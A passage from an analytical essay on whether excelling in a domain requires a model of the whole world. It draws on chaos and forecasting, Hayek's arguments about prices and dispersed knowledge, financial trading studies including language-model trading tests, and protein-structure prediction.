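The remaining reason is that distant effects become unpredictable. Barak and Edelman argue that greater skill at processing information helps less the further ahead a plan reaches. In weather forecasting, their main comparison, sophisticated models beat simple ones by a wide margin over a few days, but the advantage shrinks at longer ranges until a simple baseline, such as the seasonal average, does just as well. They also cite the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, who advises forecasters to concentrate on questions that are too hard for a rule of thumb but not so hard that nobody can beat chance.

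Extra ability helps little in a chaotic system because small errors grow quickly. If small errors in a forecast double every two days, halving the error in the initial measurements extends useful forecasts by two days. Measurements a thousand times as accurate extend them by only about 20 days.

Barak and Edelman apply this to companies by comparing an "AI CEO" with an "AI advisor". The AI CEO follows a long-term strategy too intricate for anyone to explain briefly why it should work, so the board has to trust it blindly. The advisor recommends decisions that people can check against an understandable measure, such as market share. Barak and Edelman doubt that the CEO's strategies would help much, because people are unpredictable. They expect AI to have its biggest advantage in work that people can test on its own merits, such as software or a bridge design. They present these claims as more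 likely true than false.

Barak and Edelman also cite Swedish army entrance tests, on which men who went on to run companies with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, compared with 1.2 for future doctors. They take this as a sign that long-range decisions depend less on cognitive ability. But in the same data, future heads of companies with 10 to 24 employees had scored only 0.4 above average, so ability may still help people reach the jobs with the widest responsibilities. The data also cover only the human range of ability, so they may be weak evidence about a much stronger planner.

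One reader of the essay objected that an AI needs to find only one long-range strategy that gives it a large advantage. Another pointed out that science and engineering also depend on long-term plans. The mathematician Richard Hamilton, for example, outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture long before Grigori Perelman completed the proof.

Recent evidence about people's lives fits the idea that detailed knowledge has limited value for predicting several years ahead. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) used more than 15,000 features recorded between a child's birth and age nine to predict 484 outcomes at age fifteen. They trained thousands of models for each outcome. For the typical outcome, the selected models explained about 3% of the variation, roughly one percentage point more than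 a regression using a single feature. Some outcomes, such as height, were much easier to predict, but two features predicted height nearly as well as the full procedure did. A shortage of data could account for part of the result, since the sample had only 2,121 families and larger data sets may favour complex models.

Simple methods don't always do better over longer horizons, either. When Feng and colleagues combined forecasts of US stock returns, nearly equal weights worked best one month ahead, but optimized weights did better at 12 and 24 months. They attribute the one-month result to noise in the estimates, which hides the more persistent signals over short periods.

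Still, this reason holds up better than the other three against the reply about stronger planners, because in a truly chaotic system more computing power extends the forecast only slightly. But chaos limits how far ahead a planner can usefully look, not how widely. Barak and Edelman's advisor could know a great deal about law, psychology and politics while making only short-term recommendations. Even a planner that looks one week ahead may need to know what a port strike or a new regulation will do within that week.

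## Hayek on how little each participant needs to know

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that people can act sensibly in a connected world while knowing very little about it. He thought that prices are usually enough to go on. For example, a planner worried about next week's port strike could watch the price of its imports instead of trying to model the dockers, the shipping lines and the government.

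### Knowledge of time and place

Hayek was writing in a debate about socialism. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) traces the debate to 1920, when Ludwig von Mises argued that a government that owned every factory could not run them efficiently, because nobody would buy or sell machines and so machines would have no market prices. In the 1930s Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner replied that a planning board with enough information could set the prices itself. Hayek objected that no board could have enough information. He wrote that finding the best use of resources would be a matter of pure logic if one mind had all the relevant facts, but that no mind ever has them.

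Hayek accepted that a panel of experts might be best placed to have scientific knowledge, which consists of general rules. He was more interested in knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". One person knows that a machine is standing idle, and another knows where to find spare stock when supplies fail. A shipper makes a living by filling steamers that would otherwise sail half empty. Such knowledge soon goes out of date, and statistics leave it out because they group together things that differ in location or quality. A ministry may know that the country has 500 idle lorries without knowing that one of them is ten minutes from a farm with ripe fruit.

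Hayek therefore wanted to leave decisions to the "man on the spot". Like defenders of the whole-world claim, he thought that almost anything happening anywhere might affect what this person ought to do. But he argued that the man on the spot doesn't need to know about those events, only how much harder his supplies have become to get and how much more urgently other people want what he makes.

### The tin example

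Hayek asked readers to imagine that tin has become scarcer, either because a source of supply has gone or because somebody has found a new use for it. The few people with direct knowledge of the change first move tin to the more urgent use. People who notice the resulting gap elsewhere fill it from other sources. The effect spreads to makers of tin products, then to makers of tin substitutes, and then to makers of substitutes for those substitutes. Nearly all of them adjust in the right direction, though hardly any know why tin became scarcer.

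Suppose a small factory uses tin in three products. After other costs, a kilogram of tin earns it $60 in solder, $40 in plating and $32 in toy soldiers. When tin costs $30 a kilogram, the factory makes all three. If the price rises to $35, it should stop making toy soldiers, whether the cause is a flooded mine or a battery company that has doubled its orders. Once the owner knows the price, learning the cause wouldn't change the decision. The price is a sufficient statistic for it, like the predicted arrivals at a traffic junction.

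*Friedrich Hayek's Economy of Knowledge* describes a price as both a message about scarcity and a motivation to respond to it. Having to pay $35 gives the owner a reason to give up toy soldiers that news of the flooded mine alone would not give.

The cause of a rise in the price of tin matters more when the owner makes a longer commitment. Whether to buy a new toy-soldier machine depends on the price of tin over the next ten years. The mine might reopen in a month, while the battery company will probably keep buying, but today's price is the same in both cases. If people trade tin for delivery in later years, those prices may help, but only as far ahead as the trading goes.

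Hayek thought that even a planner who had all the facts about a small, self-contained economy would rely on something like prices. The planner would give each resource a number that summed up its importance, and when something small changed, would consult only those numbers instead of retracing every connection. Such a planner would need a model of the whole economy to keep the numbers correct, but could make most decisions using very little of it.

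### Two arguments from one essay

People draw two arguments from the essay. The *price argument* is that someone acting within a market doesn't need a model of the whole economy, because prices summarise what matters. The *dispersal argument* is that nobody could have such a model. The necessary knowledge is scattered among millions of people, who often cannot put it into words, and some of it arises only when they trade.

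Either argument could be right without the other. If an AI collected every fact in the economy, the dispersal argument would be wrong, but a factory owner would still need only the price of tin. Without prices, people might need far more knowledge than anyone could gather.

In the essay, Hayek called it "just conceptually possible" that a single mind with all the dispersed information could reach the same result as the market, so he did not claim that planning is logically impossible. Martinelli (2024) suggests in *An Agent-Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning* that neither Mises nor Hayek gave a conclusive argument against central planning in principle.

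Some of Hayek's followers make a stronger claim. Boettke and Giguère, in *Markets and Machines* (2026), argue that prices exist only as a result of bargaining and exchange, so an algorithm cannot collect them beforehand. Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* cites the Walkman. Sony's surveys found no demand for a tape player that could not record, but co-founder Akio Morita had noticed people taking large stereos to the beach, and he launched it anyway in 1979. People came to want it partly because it existed, so no planner could have found that preference in earlier data.

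This is a good argument against a planner that replaces the market, but a weaker one against a planner that trades in it, because the second planner could launch a product and see who buys it, as Sony did.

Hayek's dispersal argument is also mostly about particular facts, such as which steamer has room this week, whereas the whole-world claim is about general models. A planner could understand shipping, law and human motives very well without knowing about that steamer. So even if nobody can centralise all the particular facts, as Hayek thought, a planner might still acquire a general model of how economies work.

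A 1964 essay by Hayek comes closer to setting a limit on general models. According to The Regulatory Review's *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously* (2025), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein uses the essay to argue that AI is unlikely to predict accurately what a complex system will do, because the system's parts influence one another. But a planner might still benefit from a general model's rough predictions.

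### Lee's case against a superintelligent planner

In late 2023, the journalist Timothy B. Lee applied Hayek's essay to AI risk in *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*, published in Understanding AI. He was replying to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* warned that an AI far more capable than people could take over the world. Lee thought chess had misled people. A chess program can see the whole board and the rules are simple, so more computing power always helps. Inventing a technology or running an organisation depends at least as much on knowledge, much of which is in private databases and people's heads. Lee thought Bostrom was repeating the mistake of the socialists Hayek criticised, who treated the economy as a giant chessboard.

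Lee added that, unlike computing power, knowledge is useful only for some purposes. Knowing a lot about French literature, for example, does not help anyone design a rocket. He therefore expected the best AI for designing rockets to come from rocket companies or their partners, and the best AI for designing chips to come from chip companies, so no single system would dominate. He also stressed trial and error, noting that Thomas Edison tested 1,600 materials for his light bulb's filament. Bostrom replied that a more intelligent designer could get by with fewer tests by choosing designs that would work even if some measurements were slightly wrong.

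But French literature is an easy case. Rocket companies also deal with regulators, suppliers and customers, and Lee does not discuss how much a rocket-designing AI would gain from understanding them. One reader of the essay suggested that someone at the frontier of every field would probably have many new ideas, because academic disciplines rarely mix.

Lee also suspected that AI would level off near human performance on many tasks after absorbing what people already know, but it has not done so in mathematics. *The Future Worth Building Is Human* (2026), a statement by the AI company Thinking Machines, points out that leading models are solving long-standing mathematical problems on their own. The company still accepts much of Hayek's argument. It treats chess and mathematics as exceptions because their goals are fixed and they contain no hidden knowledge, and it thinks intelligence alone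 is not enough in most other work. Thinking Machines builds tools that let customers train models on their own knowledge, so it benefits if people accept this view.

The price argument creates a problem for Lee, because it implies that an AI could benefit from knowledge it does not have. The economist David Henderson gives an example in *Teaching Notes on Hayek, "The Use of Knowledge in Society"* (2024). He paid a repairman $69.95 and learned in five minutes that his streaky dishes needed powder detergent instead of liquid. Henderson benefited from the repairman's experience without acquiring it himself. A superintelligent planner with money could hire a rocket company in the same way.

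Lee thinks people will not want to help such an AI unless they understand the task and its purpose. But the tin users in Hayek's example change their behaviour without knowing why tin is scarce, which Hayek considered the marvel of the price system. Lee's argument is stronger for weapons, since armies and defence companies might refuse to share their knowledge with a rogue AI at any price.

### What prices leave out

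The factory owner can ignore the flooded mine only because somebody else knows about it and acts on it. One planner can therefore manage with a small model, even though the market as a whole relies on a great deal of knowledge. A single AI that replaced all the traders would have to supply that knowledge itself. Davidson (2024) similarly argues in *The economic institutions of artificial intelligence* that companies can plan internally only because outside markets give them prices to plan with.

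If a smelter pollutes a river and pays nothing for the damage, the price of tin does not reflect that damage. A reader who replied to the Cosmos Institute essay listed clean air, freedom, safety and trust as things that markets alone cannot price. Liberty Fund (2017) answers critics who point to market failures by saying that Hayek valued markets for discovering new knowledge and adapting to change, not for reaching a perfect allocation. That may be a good defence of markets, but a buyer who looks only at the price still won't know about the pollution, though this does the buyer no harm until somebody sues or the government closes the smelter.

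Prices are also a poor guide when the rules change. If a government suddenly bans tin exports, yesterday's price is little use to a foreign buyer who can no longer get any. If it caps the price instead, the price can't rise when tin becomes scarce, and buyers may learn of the shortage only when deliveries fail to arrive. Hayek conceded that prices work less well as they become more rigid, although he thought other terms of a contract would partly make up for it. Traders who foresee an export ban will push up the price beforehand, so an ordinary buyer may get some warning, but only because the traders have studied the government.

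Even when prices work well, they give nobody an advantage, because every competitor can see them. Hayek's shipper profits from knowing about empty cargo space that others have missed, and some financial traders profit by spotting prices that are wrong. To outperform competitors, a planner needs to know something that prices don't yet reflect. This seriously limits the price argument, because the whole-world claim is about planners that keep improving rather than merely get by.

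But the extra knowledge can be very narrow. The shipper needs to know about ships, not the whole world. More facts may not help, either. The Cosmos Institute essay retells the economist Israel Kirzner's story of a mother who pays $5 for a toy to soothe a teething child. She then sees that it is just marbles in a plastic container, which she could have put together in her kitchen for less than a dollar. She already had the facts she needed but had not thought to use them.

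### Whether AI can centralise local knowledge

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI weakens the dispersal argument in two ways. It can turn local knowledge into a form that other people can copy, for example by learning from sales records what a shopkeeper knows from experience. It also lets a central decision-maker process much more information than a human manager could.

Their model is about who should own a business's assets, such as the ovens in a chain of cafés. Each café manager can put effort into learning local tastes, but no contract can specify exactly how much. A manager who owns the ovens has more reason to make this effort, because the knowledge would still be worth something if the manager fell out with headquarters. But headquarters can coordinate the cafés better if it owns the ovens.

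When headquarters cannot acquire the managers' knowledge, ownership by the managers always produces more value in the model, because an oven is useless without the knowledge that goes with it. This is Hayek's case. If AI makes the knowledge transferable and the cafés are alike, central ownership is better whenever:

λ > (N / K) × [1 + α(N + 1) / (N − 1)]

N is the number of cafés, and K is the number that headquarters can keep track of. α is the share of the value of a manager's extra effort that the manager could get without headquarters, and λ is how many times more valuable that effort becomes when headquarters coordinates the cafés.

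Suppose there are 11 cafés and α is 0.5. If headquarters can keep track of only two, the formula guarantees that central ownership is better if coordination makes extra effort more than 8.8 times as valuable. If AI lets headquarters keep track of all 11, the threshold falls to 1.6. Central ownership may still be better below these thresholds, because the formula gives only a sufficient condition.

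The value of λ is an assumption in the model, and much of the disagreement about prices is about how large it is. If the cafés affect one another only through the prices of flour and labour, coordination may add little, and λ will be close to 1. A planner gains more from considering the cafés together when they share a reputation or compete for the same customers, because prices then leave out more of what matters.

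Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers. Some of their evidence comes from the 1980s, when a computer system at the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies sent stores instructions on when to mix dough, which varieties to emphasise and when to hand out free samples. Walmart began linking its stores by satellite in 1987, and its central managers decided what each store would stock. The four largest US retailers' share of the market rose from less than 15% in the 1970s to more than 40%.

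These trends began long before modern AI, and concentration can rise for many reasons. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that past trends may not predict the effects of more powerful systems. The Mrs. Fields system also shows that central control does not require a broad model. It took decisions away from store managers but worked from forecasts of customer traffic and knowledge of how to sell cookies.

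Goldfarb's published discussion of the paper, *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, argues that AI could just as well move power away from headquarters. A franchise's head office often has the tacit knowledge, such as how to market the product and manage suppliers, while a manual already covers many local decisions. If AI makes the head office's knowledge transferable, a restaurant owner could forecast demand and manage stock without belonging to a chain. Goldfarb also doubts that the model supports sweeping conclusions about Hayek and socialism. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that knowledge could flow to local managers but still expect centralisation where local businesses depend heavily on one another.

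Hayek's defenders reply that AI cannot capture some local knowledge. Davidson distinguishes information, which AI is good at collecting, from knowledge that exists only in the context of a particular action. The Cosmos Institute essay describes a bank manager who senses that something is wrong when a business owner asks to extend a loan. She is reacting to his posture, the rhythm of his speech and their past dealings, but could not list everything she noticed.

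The essay admits that people once thought driving depended on knowledge of this kind, and that self-driving cars now perform well. It argues that judging people is different because it means interpreting their intentions, not just moving through physical space. A reader replied that predictions that AI will excel at one thing but falter at another "have not had a great decade". The reader accepted that total central planning is unlikely, but pointed out that society could still become far more centralised.

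That record suggests that AI can learn some knowledge that people can't put into words. Hayek's fleeting facts may be harder to centralise. Even the most intelligent planner can't know which steamer has room this week without some evidence, and the people who have that evidence may not want to share it.

### Ordinary and dominant participants

The price argument works best for participants too small to affect prices. Suppose tin costs $30,000 a tonne, and every extra 1,000 tonnes of demand raises the price by $100 a tonne. A workshop that buys ten tonnes and wants one more raises the price by ten cents a tonne, which costs it about a dollar, so it can treat the price as given.

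A manufacturer that buys 100,000 tonnes of tin and wants another 1,000 can't judge the cost from the market price alone, because its own purchase raises that price by $100 a tonne, to $30,100. It pays about $30 million for the extra tin, plus another $10 million because the rest of its tin now costs more. The extra tin therefore costs it about $40,000 a tonne.

To work this out in advance, the manufacturer has to know how miners and other buyers will respond. A small model based on its past purchases might be enough. But others also have a reason to study a buyer this large. Miners may hold back tin if they expect a large order, and the government may investigate if the manufacturer corners the market. The manufacturer has to deal with these consequences of its own actions, and it can't infer them from today's price.

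Dominant companies might also make prices less informative for everyone else. In a 2023 column for Project Syndicate, the economist Daron Acemoglu considered AI-run socialism only a superficial challenge to Hayek. A government with the necessary information might still not use it well. Stalin had enough information during the Ukrainian famine of the early 1930s, Acemoglu wrote, and used it to take as much grain as possible. Acemoglu was more worried that a few companies would control information and that much of humanity would rely on the same AI model, so he thought keeping information decentralised might require regulation. If many traders did rely on one model, prices might reflect fewer independent judgements, and planners would have more reason to investigate the world for themselves.

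Most of Hayek's argument about prices holds for an ordinary participant. A company running a drug trial can buy glassware and hire nurses without modelling the markets for either, as long as those markets work and its commitments are fairly short. It still needs to know a few things that have no market price, such as what the regulator will accept.

The argument applies much less to a dominant participant, which has to predict how people and institutions will react to it. A company that keeps making better plans may become dominant, growing until its purchases move prices. It would then need a wider model because of its size, even if its work still required only narrow knowledge. But a planner can also improve without growing. The world's best designer of drug molecules might sell its designs to other companies and never buy enough of anything to affect the price.

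## Financial trading and the search for ever wider information

Financial trading is probably the best example of a domain where excelling requires modeling the whole world. Almost any event can move a price, from a frost in Brazil to a resignation in a finance ministry, and a trader who foresees the event can profit from it. Prices already reflect what everyone knows, so beating the market requires knowledge that rivals lack. Once rivals learn it too, the trader has to find something else, and the search has no obvious end.

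Investors search widely for information. Sam Walton, the founder of Walmart, used to fly over car parks and count the cars to see how his stores were doing. Hedge funds now buy many kinds of "alternative data", which is information beyond the usual company reports and filings. *Rise of alternative data could be a boon, not a bust* (2021) mentions smartphone data, weather reports and the flights of a company's private jet, which might reveal a coming merger. Crisil Coalition Greenwich's *AI Fuels Buy-Side Spending Boom on Alternative Data* (2025) covered only 56 investment firms, but three quarters of them use such data and nearly two thirds expect to spend more on it.

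### Why prices can't contain everything

Grossman and Stiglitz concluded in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980) that prices can't reflect all information when information is costly. If they did, nobody would pay to collect any. But then no costly information would reach prices, and anyone who did pay for some would profit. Their model instead describes a market in which prices reflect only part of the information traders collect.

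In the model, a risky asset pays u = θ + ε. Traders can pay c to learn θ, but nobody can learn ε in advance. For a retailer's shares, θ might be how well its stores are selling this quarter. Traders who have paid buy more when θ is high, which pushes up the price. The others see only the price, and they can't work out θ exactly because the supply of the asset also varies at random, so a high price might mean a high θ or a small supply.

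The more traders pay for θ, the less each of them gains. The price reveals more of what they know, and there are fewer uninformed traders to profit from. Traders therefore keep buying the information until those who pay are no better off than those who don't. If some traders pay and others don't, the model then gives:

Var(u | price) / Var(u | θ) = e^(2ac)

Var(u | price) is the variance that remains for a trader who knows only the price, Var(u | θ) is the variance that remains for one who knows θ, and the coefficient a measures how much traders dislike risk. If ac is 0.1, traders who rely on the price face about 22% more variance than those who pay to learn θ. Halving the cost reduces the difference to about 11%.

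So there is always some reward for knowing more than the price reflects. But the model also implies that, after costs, a trader who looks only at the price does as well as one who buys the information, provided the information costs everyone the same. A planner that could gather information more cheaply than its rivals would have a reason to gather more. An AI that could read satellite images, court records and weather reports for almost nothing might have this advantage, at least until its rivals had similar systems.

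### Counting cars from space

In 2011 RS Metrics began selling daily counts of the cars parked outside major US retailers, taken from satellite images. *On the Capital Market Consequences of Big Data* (Katona, Painter and colleagues, 2025) examines what the counts were worth to investors. Its data run to the end of 2017 and include 4.7 million daily observations of 67,078 stores belonging to 44 companies.

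For each company and quarter, the researchers calculated the share of parking spaces that were full and compared it with the share at the same stores a year earlier. At Target, for example, it fell from 26.94% in the third quarter of 2015 to 26.37% a year later. Changes like this helped predict sales growth, even after the researchers accounted for the previous quarter's growth and the company's stock price.

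They then tested a strategy of buying shares in the quarter of retailers whose car parks had filled up most and betting against the quarter whose car parks had emptied most. In the three days around the companies' earnings reports, the first group beat the market by 1.66% and the second fell short of it by 3.10%, a difference of 4.76%. The cost of borrowing shares to bet against the second group barely reduced this difference. The images cost hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, and investors also had to pay to process them.

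Access to the images seems to have given some investors an advantage over others. In the days before a retailer reported bad results, professional short sellers increased their bets against it while individual investors bought its shares. The advantage lasted for years. On average, satellite coverage did not make prices reflect a retailer's results any earlier, and Katona and colleagues found an improvement only about three years after coverage began, as more investors adopted such data. Once enough traders have the images, prices can adjust before official figures come out, as seems to happen in the oil market. According to a study they cite, the oil price reacts more strongly to official figures on US inventories in cloudy weeks, when satellites can't see the tanks clearly, presumably because in clear weeks the price already reflects some of that information.

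Other professionals did worse too. Bonelli and Foucault (2024), in *Displaced by Big Data?*, followed about 4,000 actively managed mutual funds between 2009 and 2020. They gave a fund a high score for a stock if the fund held more than the market's share before the stock did well, or less before it did badly. After satellite data became available for a retailer, the average score for its stock fell by about a third of a standard deviation. The decline was about four times as large for funds near the retailer's headquarters or main stores. These funds had probably relied on local knowledge. The number of funds holding the stock also fell by about 20% relative to stocks without satellite coverage.

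Bonelli and Foucault also found that prices became more informative after coverage began, whereas Katona and colleagues found no average effect. Part of the difference may be that Bonelli and Foucault studied a longer period, which gave the data more time to spread.

These studies show that the market as a whole uses ever wider information, but not that any single trader does. A fund that bets on car counts needs to know that empty car parks tend to precede poor sales. RS Metrics finds the cars in the images, and neither it nor the fund has to understand why shoppers stayed at home. Many of the fund managers who lost their advantage moved into similar companies that the satellites didn't cover, where they could use their existing expertise instead of learning more about the world.

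There is some evidence that combining data sources increases trading profits. Katona and colleagues found that investors with data from both RS Metrics and its competitor Orbital Insight could have made even more money. But both companies were counting cars, so this shows the value of a more accurate count rather than of knowing about more subjects.

### Trading without a view of the economy

Some traders don't try to forecast companies' results. A market maker offers to buy a share at one price and sell it at a slightly higher one, and earns the difference when both buyers and sellers turn up. The main danger is a customer who knows more than the market maker. In 1985 Lawrence Glosten and Paul Milgrom published a model of how market makers can protect themselves without finding out what such customers know.

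Suppose a share is worth either $99 or $101, with equal probability. One customer in ten knows which, and the others buy or sell at random. Then 55% of customers will buy if the share is worth $101, and 45% will buy if it is worth $99. So when a customer wants to buy, the share is worth $100.10 on average. A market maker who sells at $100.10 and buys at $99.90 breaks even, and can make a profit by charging slightly more. If the proportion of informed customers doubles, the break-even prices become $100.20 and $99.80.

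The market maker can also learn from the orders. If one customer in ten is informed, two purchases in a row raise the share's expected value to about $100.20, whatever the buyers' reasons. The market maker can therefore use orders roughly as Hayek's factory owner used the price of tin.

The retailers' shares behaved much as this model predicts. After satellite coverage began, the cost of trading them in the weeks before an earnings report, measured by the effective spread, rose by 19%, and the amount each trade moved the price rose by 29%. Market makers could charge more for the risk of trading with better-informed customers without seeing the satellite images themselves.

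High-frequency traders may need to know even less about the economy. If an index's futures rise in Chicago, a fund that tracks the same index should soon rise in New York. The first trader to buy the fund makes a profit, and only needs to know that the two prices move together. Trading faster may require knowledge from outside finance, such as how to build a microwave link, but it doesn't require knowing why the index rose.

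These cases show that a trader can succeed with a very small model, but not that such a model is enough for the best attainable performance. In the example of the $99 and $101 share, a market maker who knew the true value could refuse the unprofitable trades and earn about 50 cents per customer instead of breaking even. But that market maker would be doing an informed investor's job and would have to bear the cost of finding out the value.

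### Many small bets

Statistical traders rely on patterns that predict prices only slightly better than chance, and bet on them thousands of times. In 1989 Richard Grinold proposed a rule for how well such a strategy can do:

IR ≈ IC × √BR

IR, the information ratio, measures performance adjusted for risk. It is the average return above a benchmark, such as a market index, divided by how much that extra return varies. IC, the information coefficient, measures skill per bet as the correlation between forecasts and results. BR, breadth, is the number of independent bets.

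A skill of 0.02 over 2,500 bets gives an information ratio of 1.0 (0.02 × 50), the same as a skill of 0.05 over 400 bets (0.05 × 20). If every bet wins or loses the same amount, a skill of 0.02 means being right 51% of the time. A trader can therefore do very well overall while knowing almost nothing about the outcome of any particular bet.

Breadth in this rule means the number of bets, not breadth of knowledge. Suppose a trader bets each week on whether each of 50 shares will reverse part of its previous week's movement. In 50 weeks the trader makes 2,500 bets, all based on a single idea about prices.

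The bets must be independent, however, so wider knowledge may become useful. *The Information Ratio of Factor Based Alpha* (Kraut, Michaud and Michaud, 2005) shows that adding more stocks can't raise the information ratio beyond a certain limit if the bets depend on the same underlying factors. For example, bets on 100 airlines may all amount to a bet on the oil price. If the results of every pair of the 2,500 bets have a correlation of just 0.01, the bets are equivalent to only about 96 independent ones. The information ratio then falls from 1.0 to about 0.2, and doubling the number of bets hardly raises it.

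To do better, the trader needs signals that go wrong at different times. Forecasts based on car parks and forecasts based on drug patents, for example, are unlikely to fail together. A trader who has used up one source of predictions may gain more from learning about a new subject than from placing more of the same bets. But the new signal could also be another pattern in prices, so traders can follow Grinold's rule and diversify their signals without a general model of the world.

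### Language models as traders

Language models are a natural test because they contain some information about almost every subject. If most traders were held back by a lack of wide knowledge, these models should have an advantage.

The best-known contest, Alpha Arena, provides little evidence on this question. The company Nof1 ran it in October and November 2025, giving six models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrencies for just over two weeks. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* reports that Qwen3 Max finished with $12,231 and GPT-5 with $4,126. But Benzinga's *ChatGPT Lost 63% Trying To Trade Crypto* reports that, according to the organiser, the models received only numerical price data. They therefore had little opportunity to use what they knew about the world, and two weeks is too short to separate skill from luck.

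*AI-Trader* (2025) gave models more opportunity to use wide knowledge by making them search for live information themselves. It tested six models on US and Chinese shares and cryptocurrencies, and most had poor returns and managed risk badly. *When Agents Trade* (2025), another live test, found that the choice of model affected results less than the choice of software that organised its decisions. Some evidence suggests that general ability matters more when conditions change. HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* reports that the gaps between ten models grew when they had to keep adapting their strategies.

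Unlike live contests, tests on past prices can be rerun, but they may also let a model rely on its memory of what happened. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Luna how individual shares had moved in 2022, without giving it any data. Its guesses had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the real movements, compared with 0.25 for the period after its training data ended.

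A test can also show false profits if it lets a trading rule use news before it is published. Wang tested a rule that bought shares after good headlines and bet against them after bad ones. The rule gained 0.32% per trade when it traded at the closing price on headlines published later that evening. It lost 0.07% per trade when it waited for publication and traded at the next opening price.

Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Doing*, hid company names and dates to keep the models from relying on memory. Ten leading models traded Chinese shares on price data from January 2024 to April 2026. Five beat the market index, which rose by 37%, and the best, Qwen3.6-Plus, gained 85%. However, most of the gains came from the market's overall rise and from holding popular types of share, such as those that had recently risen. Choosing individual shares added 0.2 percentage points to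 Claude Opus 4.7's return and reduced the other nine models' returns by 0.7 to 77.8 points.

Much narrower systems did just as well. Zhu and colleagues also trained 18 forecasting models on nine features of past prices and trading volumes. One of them gained 87%. Its largest fall from a peak was 7%, while Qwen3.6-Plus's was 24%.

Hiding the names prevented the language models from using most of what they knew about the companies, so the comparison favoured the narrow systems. But showing the names did not seem to help. When Step-3.5-Flash could see the real names and dates, it justified its trades with remarks about brands and industries, such as calling the distiller Kweichow Moutai a "liquor leader". Its median return over a series of short tests was −2.1% with the names and dates and −1.8% without them. This is only one model, and the difference is small.

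Wang tested the value of wider information more directly. Six small and mid-sized models traded US shares during a crash and recovery in 2020, a falling market in 2022 and a rising one in 2026. The models could see each headline only after it was published. In 91 runs, no model earned a statistically significant return beyond what its exposure to the market and common types of share explained. Simple rules did well, as equally weighted portfolios did against optimized ones. A rule that followed price trends gained 19.0% in 2026, while no model averaged more than 8.1%.

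For two of the models, Wang then removed the headlines or replaced them with headlines about a different company. Returns fell by an average of 0.3 percentage points without headlines and by 2.2 points with the wrong ones. Chance could explain both differences, although the test was too small to rule out a modest benefit from correct news. The most active models tended to pick shares with good news, but Wang's news score had a correlation of only 0.004 with returns over the next five days. Even if that correlation were real, Grinold's rule implies that a trader would need 62,500 independent bets to reach an information ratio of 1.0.

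None of these tests included the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better. A more general reason for the poor results is that a language model's information comes mostly from public text, and every trader can read the same headlines. That information can cover a great deal of the world without including anything the price doesn't already reflect. Knowledge earns a trader money when rivals lack it or haven't understood it, and covering more subjects doesn't guarantee either.

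More thinking might let a model draw conclusions that others have missed from public facts, but there is little sign of this so far. According to *The Price of Thought* (2026), a study by Sodha found that a model that reasoned before ranking shares had no advantage, after trading costs, over one that answered directly. Economic forecasting has similar problems. *AI cannot pick stocks* (2026), by the investment strategist Joachim Klement, describes research in which AI forecasts of inflation were poor outside the period covered by the models' training data.

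Language models may be more useful to the people who design trading strategies. Mannix (2026), in *New LLMs are proving to be surprisingly good quants*, attributes the models' promise in this work to their progress in mathematics. If so, the benefit comes from a skill that many subjects share, as in Yudkowsky's argument about common machinery, rather than from knowing more facts about the world.

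A study of human fund managers also suggests that uncommon knowledge or judgement matters. Advisor Perspectives (2026) reports that a neural network could predict about 71% of mutual funds' decisions to buy, sell or hold a share, using data from 1990 to 2023 such as fund size, flows of investors' money and the state of the economy. The trades it couldn't predict were linked to better performance, according to investingLive's *Bloomberg* (2026). But a trade might be unpredictable because the manager knew about many subjects or knew one company unusually well.

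### When rivals learn the same thing

Before costs, investors' gains and losses relative to the market cancel out. A trader can beat the market only if somebody else falls behind it, so information loses value as rivals acquire it. This pushes traders to look beyond company accounts to sources such as activity in car parks, and to find new sources once rivals have those too.

In most other domains, a fact is still just as useful when other people learn it. If two companies discover the shape of the same protein, both can use it to design better drugs, and one company's success doesn't make the other's drug less effective. An engineer can build a safe bridge using only what every other engineer knows. A planner in these fields can keep improving by making its existing model more accurate, without constantly having to find subjects its rivals have overlooked.

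How much a domain resembles trading also depends on how developers measure success. As the Thymitaq case suggests, a drug planner scored on profit would have more reason to study competitors than one scored on cured patients. Lawsuits, advertising and war are closer to trading because success depends directly on what opponents do. Even so, a lawyer can prepare for one opponent and one judge, while a trader's profits may depend on any event that moves a price.

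## Scientific prediction systems that know one subject

Systems that predict the weather or the shapes of proteins never have to outguess other people, as traders do, because a prediction doesn't change a storm's course or a protein's shape. Some of these systems now do better than methods that scientists spent decades refining, although their developers trained them on little besides data about molecules or weather. This has made them the standard counterexamples to the claim that excelling at one domain requires modeling the whole world.

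### From a sequence to a shape

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and that shape largely determines what the protein does. AlphaFold 2, from Google DeepMind, predicts the positions of the folded protein's atoms from its amino acid sequence. It also uses the sequences of related proteins and any known structures of similar ones. Related sequences help because amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to change together as species evolve. DeepMind trained the system mainly on structures that laboratories had determined by experiment.

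AlphaFold 3 and its competitors are "co-folding" models, which predict a protein's shape together with whatever is attached to it, such as DNA or a drug molecule. *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* (Masters, Mahmoud and Lill, 2025) compares AlphaFold 3's accuracy with that of older programs. AlphaFold 3 placed about 81% of small molecules within 2 ångströms (two ten-billionths of a metre) of their true position, while the best earlier program, DiffDock, managed 38%. When both were given the location of the binding site, AlphaFold 3 reached 93% and AutoDock Vina, a traditional program based on physics, reached about 60%.

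These scores may make the systems look better than they are, because test molecules can closely resemble ones in the training data. *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery* raises this concern. But predicted structures have also helped researchers find new binding molecules. *Large scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across 557 Mac1-ligand complexes* reports that researchers who searched with AlphaFold 2's structures found about as many as those who used experimental structures, and that the molecules were of similar quality.

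### From today's weather to next week's

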